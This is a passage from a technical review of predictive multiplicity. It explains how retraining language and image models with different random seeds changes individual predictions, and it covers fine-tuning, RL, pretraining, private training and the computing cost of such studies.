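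All 100 runs started from the same pretrained network. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that they differed only in the starting weights of the final classification layer and in the random batches. It also describes a later finding by Juneja and colleagues that the runs that succeeded on the hard cases lie in a different basin of the loss surface from those that failed. The failing runs behaved much as if they ignored word order. The standard test contained too few sentences where word order matters to separate the two groups.

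### Disagreement on individual texts

Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, compared individual predictions directly. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, with five seeds on each of 13 language tasks, and averaged the agreement over the ten pairs of runs. Five of the yes/no or two-choice tasks show the range:

| Task | Average accuracy | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Churn |
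|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI (does this sentence answer the question?) | 94.5% | 0.16 | 3.2% |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | 85.1% | 0.24 | 5.2% |
| WiC (does a word mean the same in two sentences?) | 68.4% | 2.83 | 20.9% |
| MultiRC (is this a right answer about the passage?) | 79.0% | 12.21 | 23.8% |
| COPA (which cause or effect is likelier?) | 73.2% | 12.83 | 32.4% |

The BoolQ runs clearly show predictive multiplicity. The five runs were almost equally accurate, but two of them gave different answers to about one question in 20. These two also gave the same wrong answer to about 12% of the questions, so this churn was only about a third of the error rate. As on ImageNet, the runs shared most of their mistakes.

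The 23.8% and 32.4% in the last two rows probably overstate the churn among near-best models. With a standard deviation of 12 points, some runs must have learned the task badly, and Zhou and colleagues kept every run. A tolerance ε would have removed the worst ones. Tasks with more training data tended to have more consistent predictions, but the correlation was moderate (0.41). No seed did better than the others across tasks, including 42, which many programmers use by default.

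Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, applied the full retraining method, including the cutoff ε, to models that classify text as toxic or non-toxic. They fine-tuned a RoBERTa model 40 times on ToxiGen, a dataset of mostly implicitly toxic statements, changing only the seed. They based ε on the statistical uncertainty in a public reference model's error rate, and 35 of the 40 runs passed. With another RoBERTa model and different training data, 16 of 20 runs passed.

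The runs that passed gave conflicting decisions on about 30% of the texts, which is a measure of ambiguity. With 35 runs, the average churn could be anywhere from 1.7%, if a single run differs from the rest on each conflicting text, to 15.4%, if the runs always split evenly. Gomez and colleagues also measured pairwise disagreement and describe it as high. They chose datasets meant to be difficult for automatic classifiers, so ordinary posts would probably produce fewer conflicts.

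Conflicts were more common on some kinds of text than on others. On one large dataset, the runs conflicted on 38% of the statements about race but only 20% of the misogynistic or misandrist ones. The models also often disagreed about examples on which all the human annotators agreed, so the conflicts were not limited to borderline texts.

### Larger models

RoBERTa-large has a few hundred million weights, while current language models have billions or more. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, retrained a much larger model, Qwen3.6, which has about 36 billion weights but uses only about 4 billion of them for each word. They taught it to reason in Greek with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights alone and trains small matrices added to them. The seed set the starting values of these matrices and the order of the examples. Three runs answered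 the same 1,000 questions with greedy decoding:

| Seed | Average score | Score on logic questions | Answers without the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The gap of 7.7 points was larger than every difference that Kirouane and Petrocheilos had previously credited to better data or training methods. Much of it may come from answer format, since the weakest run often left out the final line used for automatic scoring. Other behaviour was stable, with all three runs reasoning in Greek at similar lengths of 132 to 152 words.

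Kirouane and Petrocheilos suggest that about one run in three fails in this way, but that rate rests on a single bad run. Three runs are also too few to estimate the spread precisely. The estimated standard deviation is 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. The study reports average scores rather than individual answers, but changing the seed reduced the share of true logical statements that one model recognized from 84.7% to 17.3%, so the model's answers must have changed for at least two-thirds of those statements.

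### Seeds in reinforcement learning

Many developers apply reinforcement learning after fine-tuning. In a common version called GRPO, the model samples several answers to each problem, a program scores them, and an update to the weights makes the better answers more likely. This sampling happens during training and affects the weights, so a new sampling seed does produce a new model.

*WinDOM* (2026) trained models with different random seeds to locate items on a computer screen. The seed picked 8,000 training prompts from a larger pool, set their order and controlled how answers were sampled. The starting weights were identical in every run. Because the seed chose the prompts, the runs differed slightly in their training data, so this procedure is not quite the same as the retraining in other multiplicity studies.

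Two other papers from 2026, *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) and *QLPO* (2026), repeated GRPO training with three seeds and averaged each run's accuracy over several benchmarks:

| Study | Model size (weights) | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across seeds (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Illusion of Diversity* | 1.5 billion | 48.4% | 0.46 |
| *The Illusion of Diversity* | 7 billion | 58.9% | 0.44 |
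| *QLPO* | 3 billion | 43.0% | 0.7 |
| *QLPO* | 7 billion | 68.7% | 0.5 |

These spreads are small, but averaging over five or six benchmarks lets gains on one cancel losses on another, and the figures do not show whether the runs solved the same problems. The models also differed in ways accuracy does not capture. In *QLPO*, average answer length had a standard deviation of about 12% across seeds.

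*When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) reports separate results for three seeds of a 7-billion-weight model on AIME, a mathematics competition. The model was right in 8.4%, 7.6% and 8.7% of single answers, and solved 43.3%, 47.8% and 44.4% of problems at least once in 256 attempts. The second seed had the worst result for a single answer but the best over 256 attempts, which suggests that this run produced more varied answers. Some of the difference could also be sampling noise.

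Seeds can affect a model's apparent opinions too. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained three models on mixtures of examples with different political leanings, using five training procedures and three seeds. The models were scored on agreement with the Democratic Party, and the typical spread between seeds ranged from 0.012 to 0.076, depending on the model and procedure. The seed generally mattered less with DPO, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers and does no sampling during training. This score is also an aggregate, so it does not show how many individual answers changed.

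### Repeating pretraining

Fine-tuning studies usually start every run from the same pretrained network and so miss any disagreement that pretraining itself causes. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, measured both parts. They pretrained BERT-base 25 times with different starting weights and data orders, then fine-tuned each copy five times per task. The table converts their agreement rates on individual inputs into churn:

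| Task | New fine-tuning seed only | New seeds for both stages |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | 2.9% | 4.4% |
| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 5.0% | 5.9% |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 6.4% | 9.9% |
| HANS, cases where the sentence does not follow | 11.7% | 18.1% |
| RTE (like MNLI, with far fewer training examples) | 25.7% | 27.0% |

Across all the classification tasks tested, changing only the fine-tuning seed produced 65% to 95% as much churn as changing both the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds. Repeating only fine-tuning, which takes less compute than pretraining, therefore finds most of the disagreement for models like BERT. It misses more on MNLI and HANS, where pretraining seeds account for about a third of the churn. On the HANS cases in the table, accuracy varied by nearly 20 points across pretraining seeds.

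The choice of pretraining seed also affected a measure of gender bias. Sellam and colleagues trained 25 models from one pretrained copy of BERT and 25 from another to identify whom a pronoun refers to. The average bias score was 0.37 for the first group and 0.57 for the second. Researchers who study bias using only one pretrained copy could therefore mistake an effect of that copy's seed for a property of BERT.

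*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is the main public collection of text-generating models trained with different seeds. It has ten seeds for each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, and all 50 runs used the same 300-billion-token text collection (a token is a word or part of a word). The seeds changed the starting weights and the make-up of the batches. Average accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, except in two runs of the largest size whose loss had spiked during training.

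The answers to individual questions were much less consistent. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement on multiple-choice questions with Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two runs agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by guessing. On two sets of school science questions, κ ended at about 0.5. With four equally popular options, $p_e$ is 0.25, so two runs agree on about 62% of the questions and disagree on about 38%. The models are small and often wrong, which leaves a lot of room for conflict.

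Agreement peaked at a κ of about 0.7 after roughly 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, then fell while accuracy improved. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, offer a likely explanation. They measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-token probabilities of models trained with five of the ten seeds at each size. Between about steps 16 and 256, the models grew more alike because they all learned how common each word is. They then diverged until about step 2,000 as they began to use the surrounding text differently. After that, the larger models slowly converged again, but the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started.

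After training, runs agreed most on frequent words and grammatical words such as "the" and "of", and least on rare words and on nouns, verbs and adjectives. For rare words, the trained models differed more than they had with their initial random weights. Fehlauer and colleagues compare probabilities, so their results cannot be converted directly into churn figures like the 17.3% that Summers and Dinneen found for next-word predictions.

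### Pretraining at a billion weights and above

Studies that repeat pretraining for larger models mostly publish average scores:

- Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, trained 20 models with about a billion weights, ten with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks that varied more between seeds also varied more between the last saved versions of a single run.
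- *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained 1.3-billion-weight models with eight seeds and found large differences in benchmark accuracy, even when the data order was fixed and only the starting weights varied.
- *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) found average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 with three seeds. Scores on a single grammar test varied more, by 1.6 points.

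Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) appear to have published the largest repeated pretraining experiment, in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*. They trained ten models with 7 billion weights, each on 210 billion tokens, varying the starting weights but not the data order. Current leading models are far larger, and companies may have repeated bigger runs without publishing them.

Madaan and colleagues report how much the average scores varied, but not how often two models answered the same question differently. A rough estimate is possible if the runs make independent errors, as Jordan found for image classifiers. Suppose a share e of runs get a question wrong. The question then adds e(1−e) to the variance of the number of right answers, and the chance that one of two runs is right and the other wrong is 2e(1−e). The share of questions on which two runs differ in this way is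 therefore 2n times the variance of accuracy, where n is the number of questions. The last column applies this formula to four multiple-choice tests:

| Test | Questions | Average accuracy | Standard deviation (points) | Estimated share where only one of two runs is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choose the likeliest continuation) | 10,042 | 70.1% | 0.12 | 3% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 1,838 | 76.9% | 0.39 | 6% |
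| COPA | 100 | 78.8% | 2.04 | 8% |
| ARC-Challenge (hard school science) | 1,165 | 39.7% | 0.87 | 18% |

The standard deviation is 17 times larger on COPA than on HellaSwag, but the estimated shares differ by less than a factor of three because COPA has only 100 questions. The estimates are uncertain because ten runs determine a variance only to within a factor of about two or three, and the estimates would be too high if some runs were really better than others. They also leave out questions that both runs get wrong with different answers, which could be common on ARC-Challenge, where the models are wrong about 60% of the time. Van der Wal and colleagues note that the saved versions of these models are not public, so outside researchers cannot check the estimates by comparing the models' answers.

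## Why retraining is the reference, and which models it misses

Nearly all the figures so far come from retraining, because methods that map out every good model exist only for simple model classes. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* lists these methods. For linear classifiers, the search by Marx and colleagues computes ambiguity and discrepancy exactly. For sparse decision trees, an algorithm by Xin and colleagues rules out large parts of the space of possible trees and stores every tree that meets the tolerance. For sparse generalized additive models, which add up one curve per feature, Chen and colleagues approximate the set of good models with ellipsoids. Nobody has an equivalent for neural networks, and Hsu and Calmon note that the number of local minima in a network can grow exponentially with the number of weights.

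*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) describes the two remaining options as sampling the set and searching it for models with chosen properties. Retraining is a form of sampling that needs only the original training program and a new seed, so it works for any architecture.

Retraining with different random seeds samples models that a developer could have deployed, because each comes from the same training program as the deployed one. Ganesh and colleagues define the "good models" in a study of multiplicity as those likely to reach deployment. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) point out that choosing a model on accuracy alone, the default in many settings, does not single out one model.

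### One recipe or the whole Rashomon set

Researchers use retraining to estimate two quantities. The first is the variation that a single training recipe produces. A recipe fixes the dataset, architecture and settings, and leaves only the random numbers free. It therefore defines a probability distribution over trained networks, and each run is an independent draw from it. This makes churn, score variance and μ(x), with the usual correction for the number of runs, unbiased estimates for that recipe.

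The other quantity is the variation across the whole Rashomon set, which includes every setting of the weights with a low enough loss, even settings that training would almost never reach. Here retraining gives only a lower bound. Suppose S is the set of retrained models and R is the full Rashomon set that contains it. For any input x and baseline model $h_0$,

$$\max_{h \in S}\,\mathbf{1}[h(x)\neq h_0(x)] \;\le\; \max_{h \in R}\,\mathbf{1}[h(x)\neq h_0(x)],$$

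where the indicator is 1 if the two models predict different classes and 0 otherwise. The right-hand side covers all the models on the left and possibly more, so it can't be smaller. Averaging over inputs gives ambiguity, which is therefore at least as high for R as for S. The same reasoning applies to discrepancy and the viable prediction range, which also depend on the most extreme models.

Hsu and Calmon call this property monotonicity and require it of any measure of multiplicity. The standard deviation of scores, one of the measures catalogued by Ganesh and colleagues, lacks it. If two models score an input at 0.2 and 0.8, the standard deviation is 0.30. Adding two models that score it at 0.5 lowers this to 0.21. Churn and μ(x) are also averages, so the lower bound doesn't apply to them either.

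The bound also requires the retrained models to belong to the Rashomon set, which researchers can't check exactly because they don't know the lowest possible loss. Suppose the best possible network has a loss of 0.20, the best run has 0.22 and ε is 0.01. A study that measures ε from its best run accepts losses up to 0.23, although the true set ends at 0.21. The ambiguity among the accepted runs is a valid lower bound only for a tolerance of 0.03 or more.

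The bound can be very loose. Ridge regression, a linear method that predicts a number and penalizes large weights, shows this clearly because its Rashomon set has an exact formula:

$$(w-w^*)^\top A\,(w-w^*) \le \varepsilon, \qquad A = X^\top X+\lambda I.$$

Here $w^*$ is the best weight vector, $X$ is the table of training inputs and λ is the strength of the penalty. The loss surface is a single bowl, so the good models fill an ellipsoid around its lowest point. Their predictions for an input x range over $w^{*\top}x \pm \sqrt{\varepsilon\,x^\top A^{-1}x}$. With one weight, a best value of 0.5, A = 100 and ε = 1, every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 qualifies, and predictions for an input of 3 range from 1.2 to 1.8. Retraining reaches the lowest point each time and always predicts 1.5, so it would find no multiplicity.

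Deep networks have many minima, so retraining finds much more variation in them, but it still misses some. In Hsu and Calmon's tests, 100 networks with different starting weights gave a lower Rashomon Capacity than adversarial weight perturbation, which searches for extreme scores. Retraining with new seeds only samples models at random.

Variation across runs of the same training recipe shows whether an applicant's loan refusal depended on the luck of one run. Finding out whether any equally accurate model would have approved the loan requires considering the whole set of such models. The whole set also matters for discrimination because, as Black and colleagues argue, the existence of many equally accurate models puts pressure on developers to look for the least discriminatory one. Failing to find a fairer model among 50 retrained networks is weak evidence that none exists in the whole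 set.

### Data and settings that stay fixed

Retraining changes only the seed, so it can't show the effect of changing the data, the architecture or the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate and batch size). Ganesh and colleagues criticize much of the formal work on multiplicity for fixing the data or the type of model, which leaves out choices developers make while collecting and cleaning data.

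*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* measures, in a controlled experiment with decision trees, what retraining on the same data misses. Four groups of trees used the same grid of depths, splitting rules and random seeds, but their training data varied by different amounts, from not at all to fully. Trees trained on the same data behaved alike even where the two classes overlapped, and their score-based ambiguity was far below that of the other three groups. The gap is probably smaller for deep networks, since a seed influences a decision tree much less than it does a deep network. In the ResNet-18 experiment by Jiang and colleagues, new starting weights produced only about an eighth less disagreement than new training photographs.

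Data cleaning can also affect multiplicity. In *Data as a Lever*, Ganesh, Hsu and Farnadi (2025) compared ways of filling in missing values in an income-prediction dataset and found that multiplicity ranged from 14% to 24%, depending on the method. A developer who retrained on only one completed dataset would miss this variation.

For yes/no predictions, the disagreement from seeds alone, averaged over versions of the training data, is never more than the disagreement when both the seed and the data vary. Suppose 90% of runs predict yes for an input when they train on one version of the data, and 50% do when they train on another. If p is the share of runs that predict yes, μ(x) = 4p(1−p) is 0.36 for the first version and 1 for the second, or 0.68 on average. If each run also picks its version at random, 70% of runs predict yes and μ(x) is 0.84. Mixing versions never gives less than the average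 of the separate values because 4p(1−p) is concave. A particular version can still have more seed disagreement than the mixture, as the second does here.

Some researchers therefore vary both the training sample and the seed. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a doctoral thesis, trained 101 random forests (collections of decision trees) on random resamples of the COMPAS data and repeated this ten times. The forests split almost evenly on about 20% of the people in the data, so those predictions were close to coin flips. This design measures the combined arbitrariness from the sample and the seed, but not how much comes from each.

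Comparing multiplicity between datasets is also difficult because the result depends on how the tolerance is defined. Suppose a developer accepts any model with an error rate of at most 25%, and the best model's error rate is 20% with one cleaning method and 23% with another. Fewer models will usually reach 25% with the second method, so ambiguity tends to fall even though the second dataset is harder. If the developer instead accepts models within two points of the best one for each dataset, the cutoffs are 22% and 25%, and the easier dataset no longer has a wider margin.

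Ganesh, Hsu and Farnadi favour a shared cutoff because they think the standard for a good model should depend on the task, not on how the data was cleaned. They prove that, under such a cutoff, the Rashomon set of the harder dataset lies inside that of the easier one. The proof covers binary classification when the datasets differ in a single example, and that example must be harder for all the good models in one dataset than in the other. They conjecture that the result also holds for larger differences, and their experiments support this.

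### Whether to discard inaccurate runs

*Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration* rejects every run whose loss exceeds the tolerance, while Kulynych and colleagues keep all runs. This choice can change μ(x) a great deal. Suppose 90 of 100 runs learn a task well and all predict the positive class for an input, while the other ten fail to learn and predict the negative class. Then μ(x) is about 0.36 if all runs are kept and 0 if the failed ones are rejected.

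The argument for discarding clearly worse runs is that they are not real competitors. Hsu and Calmon cite an argument by Creel and Hellman that using a provably more accurate classifier does no moral harm. If a bank discards a failed run, an applicant whom only that run would have approved has not suffered from an arbitrary choice, because the bank had a good reason to discard it. Ganesh and colleagues similarly distinguish multiplicity, which concerns only the good models, from prediction uncertainty, which concerns all possible models.

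Kulynych and colleagues accept that filtering is valid in theory but object to it in private training, where the seed determines the protective noise. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) explains that fixing the seed, or selecting it by a criterion that an attacker knows or can copy, makes the noise less uncertain and breaks the privacy guarantee. A developer who wants to keep that guarantee therefore can't simply train many private models and deploy the most accurate or the fairest one.

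Outside private training, a study should filter runs the way the developer would. If a company trains once and deploys the result, the study should include every run. If the company checks accuracy first, the study should apply the same check. The choice hardly matters for image classifiers after long training, because nearly all runs are about equally good. It matters more for fine-tuned language models such as BERT-large, because some runs fail badly.

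Stopping every run at the same accuracy, as Heljakka and colleagues did, makes a filter unnecessary. But finding an accuracy that all the networks can reach usually takes extra training runs, and stopping there changes the training recipe, since a developer would normally let each run finish.

### The experiments with private training

Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can affect a trained model. A training procedure T has this property if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set A of possible models,

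$$\Pr[T(D)\in A] \le e^{b}\,\Pr[T(D')\in A]+\delta.$$

The number b is the privacy budget, usually written as ε in the literature, as is the Rashomon tolerance. A smaller budget means stronger privacy. When δ is 0, one record can raise the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 1.65 with a budget of 0.5, and at most 12.2 with a budget of 2.5. Training procedures meet the condition by adding random noise, and a smaller budget requires more noise.

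Kulynych and colleagues first worked out the effect on μ(x) for a simple method, which trains a logistic regression (a linear yes/no classifier) normally and then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight. The share of private models that say yes to an input x is

$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w^\top x}{\lVert x\rVert\,\sigma}\right),$$

where w holds the weights before the noise, $\lVert x\rVert$ is the length of the input vector and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $w^\top x/\lVert x\rVert$ is 1, then μ(x) = 4p(1−p) is 0.09 for σ = 0.5, 0.53 for σ = 1 and 0.85 for σ = 2. Halving the budget doubles σ, so a prediction that was almost stable can become nearly random.

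They measured more practical methods by retraining. For four small medical and financial datasets, they trained 5,000 logistic regressions at each of eight privacy budgets from 0.5 to 2.5, adding noise to the loss function. For CIFAR-10, they trained 50 neural networks per budget with DP-SGD, which adds noise to the gradient at every step. The table shows the tightest and loosest budgets reported for each dataset. Performance is accuracy for CIFAR-10 and AUC for the others. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 50%.

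| Dataset | Performance, tightest budget (± standard deviation) | Average μ(x) | Performance, loosest budget (± standard deviation) | Average μ(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography (is a tumour malignant?) | 75.6% ± 9.0 | 0.62 | 84.6% ± 2.4 | 0.25 |
| Contraception (choice of method) | 57.5% ± 6.7 | 0.90 | 68.5% ± 2.1 | 0.37 |
| Dermatology (diagnosis) | 62.2% ± 19.8 | 0.96 | 82.7% ± 9.5 | 0.70 |
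| Credit (card approval) | 52.2% ± 16.0 | 1.00 | 62.4% ± 13.1 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | 65.4% ± 0.3 | 0.11 | 71.1% ± 0.3 | 0.06 |

Disagreement rose on every dataset as privacy tightened. One record in the mammography data describes a 56-year-old patient with a malignant tumour. With a privacy budget of 2.5, roughly 16% of the models call the tumour benign, and μ(x) is about 55%. With a budget of 0.5, 42% call it benign, and μ(x) is about 97%. With 5,000 models per budget, the error in each figure is at most 8 points with 95% confidence, so chance can't explain the increase.

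μ(x) varies widely between inputs, which the averages don't show. At the tightest privacy budget on CIFAR-10, the median μ(x) is 0, but μ(x) is at least 0.81 for 5% of the photographs. In the contraception data, predictions for people aged 16 to 30 were less stable than for those between 30 and 40. These gaps narrowed as privacy tightened, because μ(x) approached 1 for almost everyone.

Predictive multiplicity requires models of nearly equal quality, so not all of this disagreement counts. On the credit data at the tightest budget, the average model is barely better than guessing and the standard deviation of AUC is 16 points. Many of those 5,000 models are bad, and a performance tolerance would exclude them. The CIFAR-10 networks don't have this problem, since their accuracies differ by only a few tenths of a point.

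Kulynych and colleagues tested whether the loss of accuracy explains the disagreement, using a test set of 20,000 examples. Models with the same accuracy but different privacy budgets still had different amounts of disagreement, so the noise has a direct effect. A one-point drop in accuracy was enough to raise μ(x) from 0 to 0.8 for some examples. A more accurate private method might therefore not be more consistent. This evidence comes from one artificial dataset with two features and well-separated classes.

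The experiments also differ in which source of randomness they isolate. Kulynych and colleagues define μ(x) over the privacy noise alone, with everything else fixed, including the starting weights. This makes little difference for logistic regression, where training without noise has a single best solution, so all the disagreement must come from the noise. A neural network would disagree with its retrained copies even without the noise, but the published CIFAR-10 figures include no networks trained without noise.

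If μ(x) is measured by retraining on private records, telling a doctor how stable a diagnosis is, or withholding unstable diagnoses, can reveal something about those records. Kulynych and colleagues leave a private way to measure μ(x) as an open problem.

### Seeds as a control

The missing CIFAR-10 comparison would have served as a control. Any study that changes something in training and counts how many predictions change also needs to measure how many would change with only a new seed. If the ten yes/no answers follow from each network's top-scoring class, the average μ(x) of 0.11 at the tightest budget corresponds to a churn of about 28%. The error rate at that budget is 35%, and ordinary networks with that error rate could easily disagree as much. The comparison between budgets is more informative, because churn falls by almost half from the tightest to the loosest budget while error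 falls by only about a sixth. This suggests that noise adds disagreement beyond what lower accuracy would cause.

In *Leave-one-out Unfairness*, Black and Fredrikson (2021) studied a much smaller change, removing one training example. One of their networks predicted with 87% confidence that a 51-year-old self-employed woman earned more than $50,000. When they removed an unrelated 39-year-old man from the training data, the new network predicted the opposite. In a face-matching model, 12% of predictions changed between datasets that differed in one image, while accuracy changed by less than two points.

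They repeated the removal with 100 different examples per dataset (50 for faces) and counted the inputs whose prediction changed at least once. The share ranged from about 4% to 77% across five datasets. The fair comparison is therefore with the ambiguity across the same number of seeds.

Black and Fredrikson kept the seed and starting weights the same in every comparison and made the GPU operations repeatable. Removing a training example therefore triggered the change, but this doesn't show that the missing example matters more than any other small disturbance. Summers and Dinneen found that changing the last digit of one weight produces nearly as much disagreement as a new seed, and removing an example disturbs training at least that much. Repeating the experiment with several seeds showed that the instability did not depend on one particular seed.

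Their formal definition handles the problem better than the experiment does. Black and Fredrikson define leave-one-out unfairness for an input x as

$$\max_{i,k}\,\bigl|\Pr[h_S(x)=k]-\Pr[h_{S\setminus i}(x)=k]\bigr|,$$

where $h_S$ is a model trained on the dataset S, $h_{S\setminus i}$ is one trained without example i, and k is a class. The probabilities are over the randomness of training. If half of all runs say yes to an input both with and without the example, its unfairness is 0, as it should be. With a single fixed seed, every probability is 0 or 1, and the same input may well count as changed.

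Estimating the probabilities properly requires retraining many times with the example and many times without it. With 100 runs of each kind, the difference between two shares near 50% has a standard deviation of about 7 points, so the method would miss effects smaller than roughly 14 points.

Fairness research also needs retraining with different seeds as a control. *Your fairness may vary* (2021) fine-tuned language models to detect toxic text and measured the gap in error rates between groups of people, where 0 means no gap. For one large model, DeBERTa-L, changing only the seed moved this gap between 0.11 and 0.30, while balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on toxic and harmless text) stayed between 0.79 and 0.80. A method for reducing bias that cut the gap from 0.30 to 0.15 in a single pair of runs might therefore have had no effect. *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?* (2021)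 surveyed fairness papers and found that only 34.4% used multiple identical training runs.

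## What retraining costs

Many studies train a model only once, and computing power is one reason. The cost of a retraining study depends on how many near-best models it needs (m), how long one run takes (t) and the share of runs that finish within the tolerance ε (a):

$$\text{cost} \approx \frac{m\,t}{a} + m\,(s + n\,q).$$

The first term is the cost of training. If half of the runs pass, the study has to train two networks for each one it keeps. If it keeps every run, a = 1. In the second term, s is the cost of storing one model, q is the cost of one prediction and n is the number of inputs.

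Researchers often settle for 100 training runs or fewer. Kulynych and colleagues derived a bound under which 5,000 runs are enough to estimate μ(x) for one input with an error of at most 0.08.

### Time per run

*Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* reports how long retraining took on several tasks. The first two rows of this table are networks with one hidden layer for tabular data, and the other two are large image networks. The last two columns are multiples of the measured times.

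| Task | Seconds per run | 100 runs | 5,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Approval | 0.51 | 51 seconds | 43 minutes |
| Adult Income | 19.35 | 32 minutes | 27 hours |
| CIFAR-10 (VGG16) | 485 | 13 hours | 28 days |
| CIFAR-100 (ResNet50) | 3,985 | 4.6 days | 231 days |

The runs are independent, so a laboratory with 231 identical machines could finish the last job in a day, but it would use the same total computing time and electricity.

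The time also depends heavily on the training recipe. The VGG16 runs took about eight minutes each, and the reference network in that design was 81.6% accurate on the test photographs. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (Jordan, 2024) describes a recipe that reaches 94% in 3.29 seconds on an NVIDIA A100. At that speed, 5,000 runs take 4.6 hours. Different hardware may explain part of the difference in speed, but Jordan's network is also far smaller, with about 2 million weights compared with VGG16's 138 million.

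Jordan designed the recipe partly for studies that need huge numbers of networks. In Jordan's earlier work with 240,000 networks, each run at the longest setting took about 72 seconds on an A100, so the 60,000 runs at that setting took about 50 days of GPU time. The new recipe could train 60,000 networks in a little over two days of GPU time.

However, the fast recipe removes some of the randomness that a seed normally controls. It calculates the first layer's weights from the training images and freezes them, so they are the same in every run. Many of the other starting weights are fixed too, and after the first pass the program flips each image on alternate passes instead of at random. Its churn may therefore differ from that of an ordinary ResNet. Fast recipes are useful for studying how disagreement behaves in general, but a bank has to retrain with its own recipe to find out how arbitrary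 its own model's decisions are.

### Runs that miss the tolerance

Retraining can take a long time even when each run is fast, if most runs miss the tolerance. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration* measured the share of retrained networks whose loss was within 0.004 of the reference network's. The last two columns are calculated from those shares and the measured times.

| Dataset | Passes through the data, per run | Share of runs within ε = 0.004 | Runs needed for 100 models | Training time per model kept |
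|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 20–55 | 81.25% | 123 | 24 seconds |
| Mammography | 11–19 | 38.11% | 262 | 0.8 seconds |
| Bank Marketing | 1–9 | 24.67% | 405 | 32 seconds |
| Credit Approval | 35–60 | 2.67% | 3,750 | 19 seconds |
| Dermatology | 1–9 | 2.11% | 4,740 | 5 seconds |

A Credit Approval run is 38 times as fast as an Adult Income run, but getting a model that passes takes almost as long, because only 16 of the 600 Credit Approval runs passed. At a stricter tolerance of ε = 0.001, only two of the 600 passed, so getting 100 passing models would take roughly 30,000 runs. For Adult Income, 29.5% of runs still passed at that tolerance, so 100 passing models would take about 340 runs.

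These shares partly reflect the design of the experiment. The reference networks trained for 100 passes through the data. The researchers gave the retrained networks fewer passes, and varied the number, because they wanted models at many levels of loss and changing the seed gives little control over the final loss. A network that stops early often has a higher loss. The low share for Credit Approval therefore doesn't mean that a bank repeating its usual training recipe would have to reject 97% of its runs. Differences between the retrained networks also come from both the seed and the length of training.

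When every run follows the same full recipe, the share of runs that pass can be much higher. Gomez and colleagues kept 35 of their 40 toxicity classifiers, and at that rate 100 models take about 114 runs. A researcher can estimate the share from a small pilot before setting a budget, but if the share is very low, the pilot may contain no passing runs. With a true share of 2.67%, this would happen in 44% of 30-run pilots.

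### Storing and querying the models

Storage needs are small in comparison. At four bytes per weight, a ResNet50 with 25.6 million weights takes up about 100 megabytes, so 5,000 copies need about 500 gigabytes. If the test set is fixed, a researcher can save each network's scores on it and then delete the network. For 10,000 images and 100 classes, those scores take up 4 megabytes per network.

A bank that wants to check the stability of each new decision has to keep all m models and run every one of them on each application, so each prediction takes m times as much compute. The extra compute hardly matters for a small tabular network, but it does for a chatbot. The research group Epoch AI estimates that a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours to answer a 100-word message, including a share of the energy that went into developing the model. At that rate, one answer from each of 100 retrained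 copies would take about 60 watt-hours.

### How researchers cut back

Researchers usually train fewer networks when the networks are larger. Kulynych and colleagues, for instance, trained 5,000 models per setting on tabular data but 50 on CIFAR-10.

*Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration* cut back in the same way, retraining 600 to 900 networks per tabular dataset but only 120 on CIFAR-10 and 80 on CIFAR-100. At the measured speed, the 80 CIFAR-100 runs took about 3.7 days. The researchers skipped retraining for two detectors that find people in photographs because it would have taken too long.

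Picard set a budget of 1,000 hours on an NVIDIA V100 GPU and spent half of it finding suitable networks and training settings. The 10,000 short CIFAR-10 runs took about 83 hours. The 150 ImageNet runs took about 440 hours, even though each only fine-tuned a pretrained network. Picard estimated that training the ImageNet networks from scratch would take 50 to 100 times as much computation, or 22,000 to 44,000 hours (2.5 to 5 years) on one GPU.

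A small group can now do a moderate number of training runs. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) studies methods that make a trained network forget some of its training data. It used a single GPU to train 75 ResNet-18s from scratch on each of three versions of CIFAR, with up to 200 passes per run. It then repeated the forgetting step with ten seeds for each network, on the same GPU. With 75 runs, the guaranteed error for one input's μ(x) is still about 0.75.

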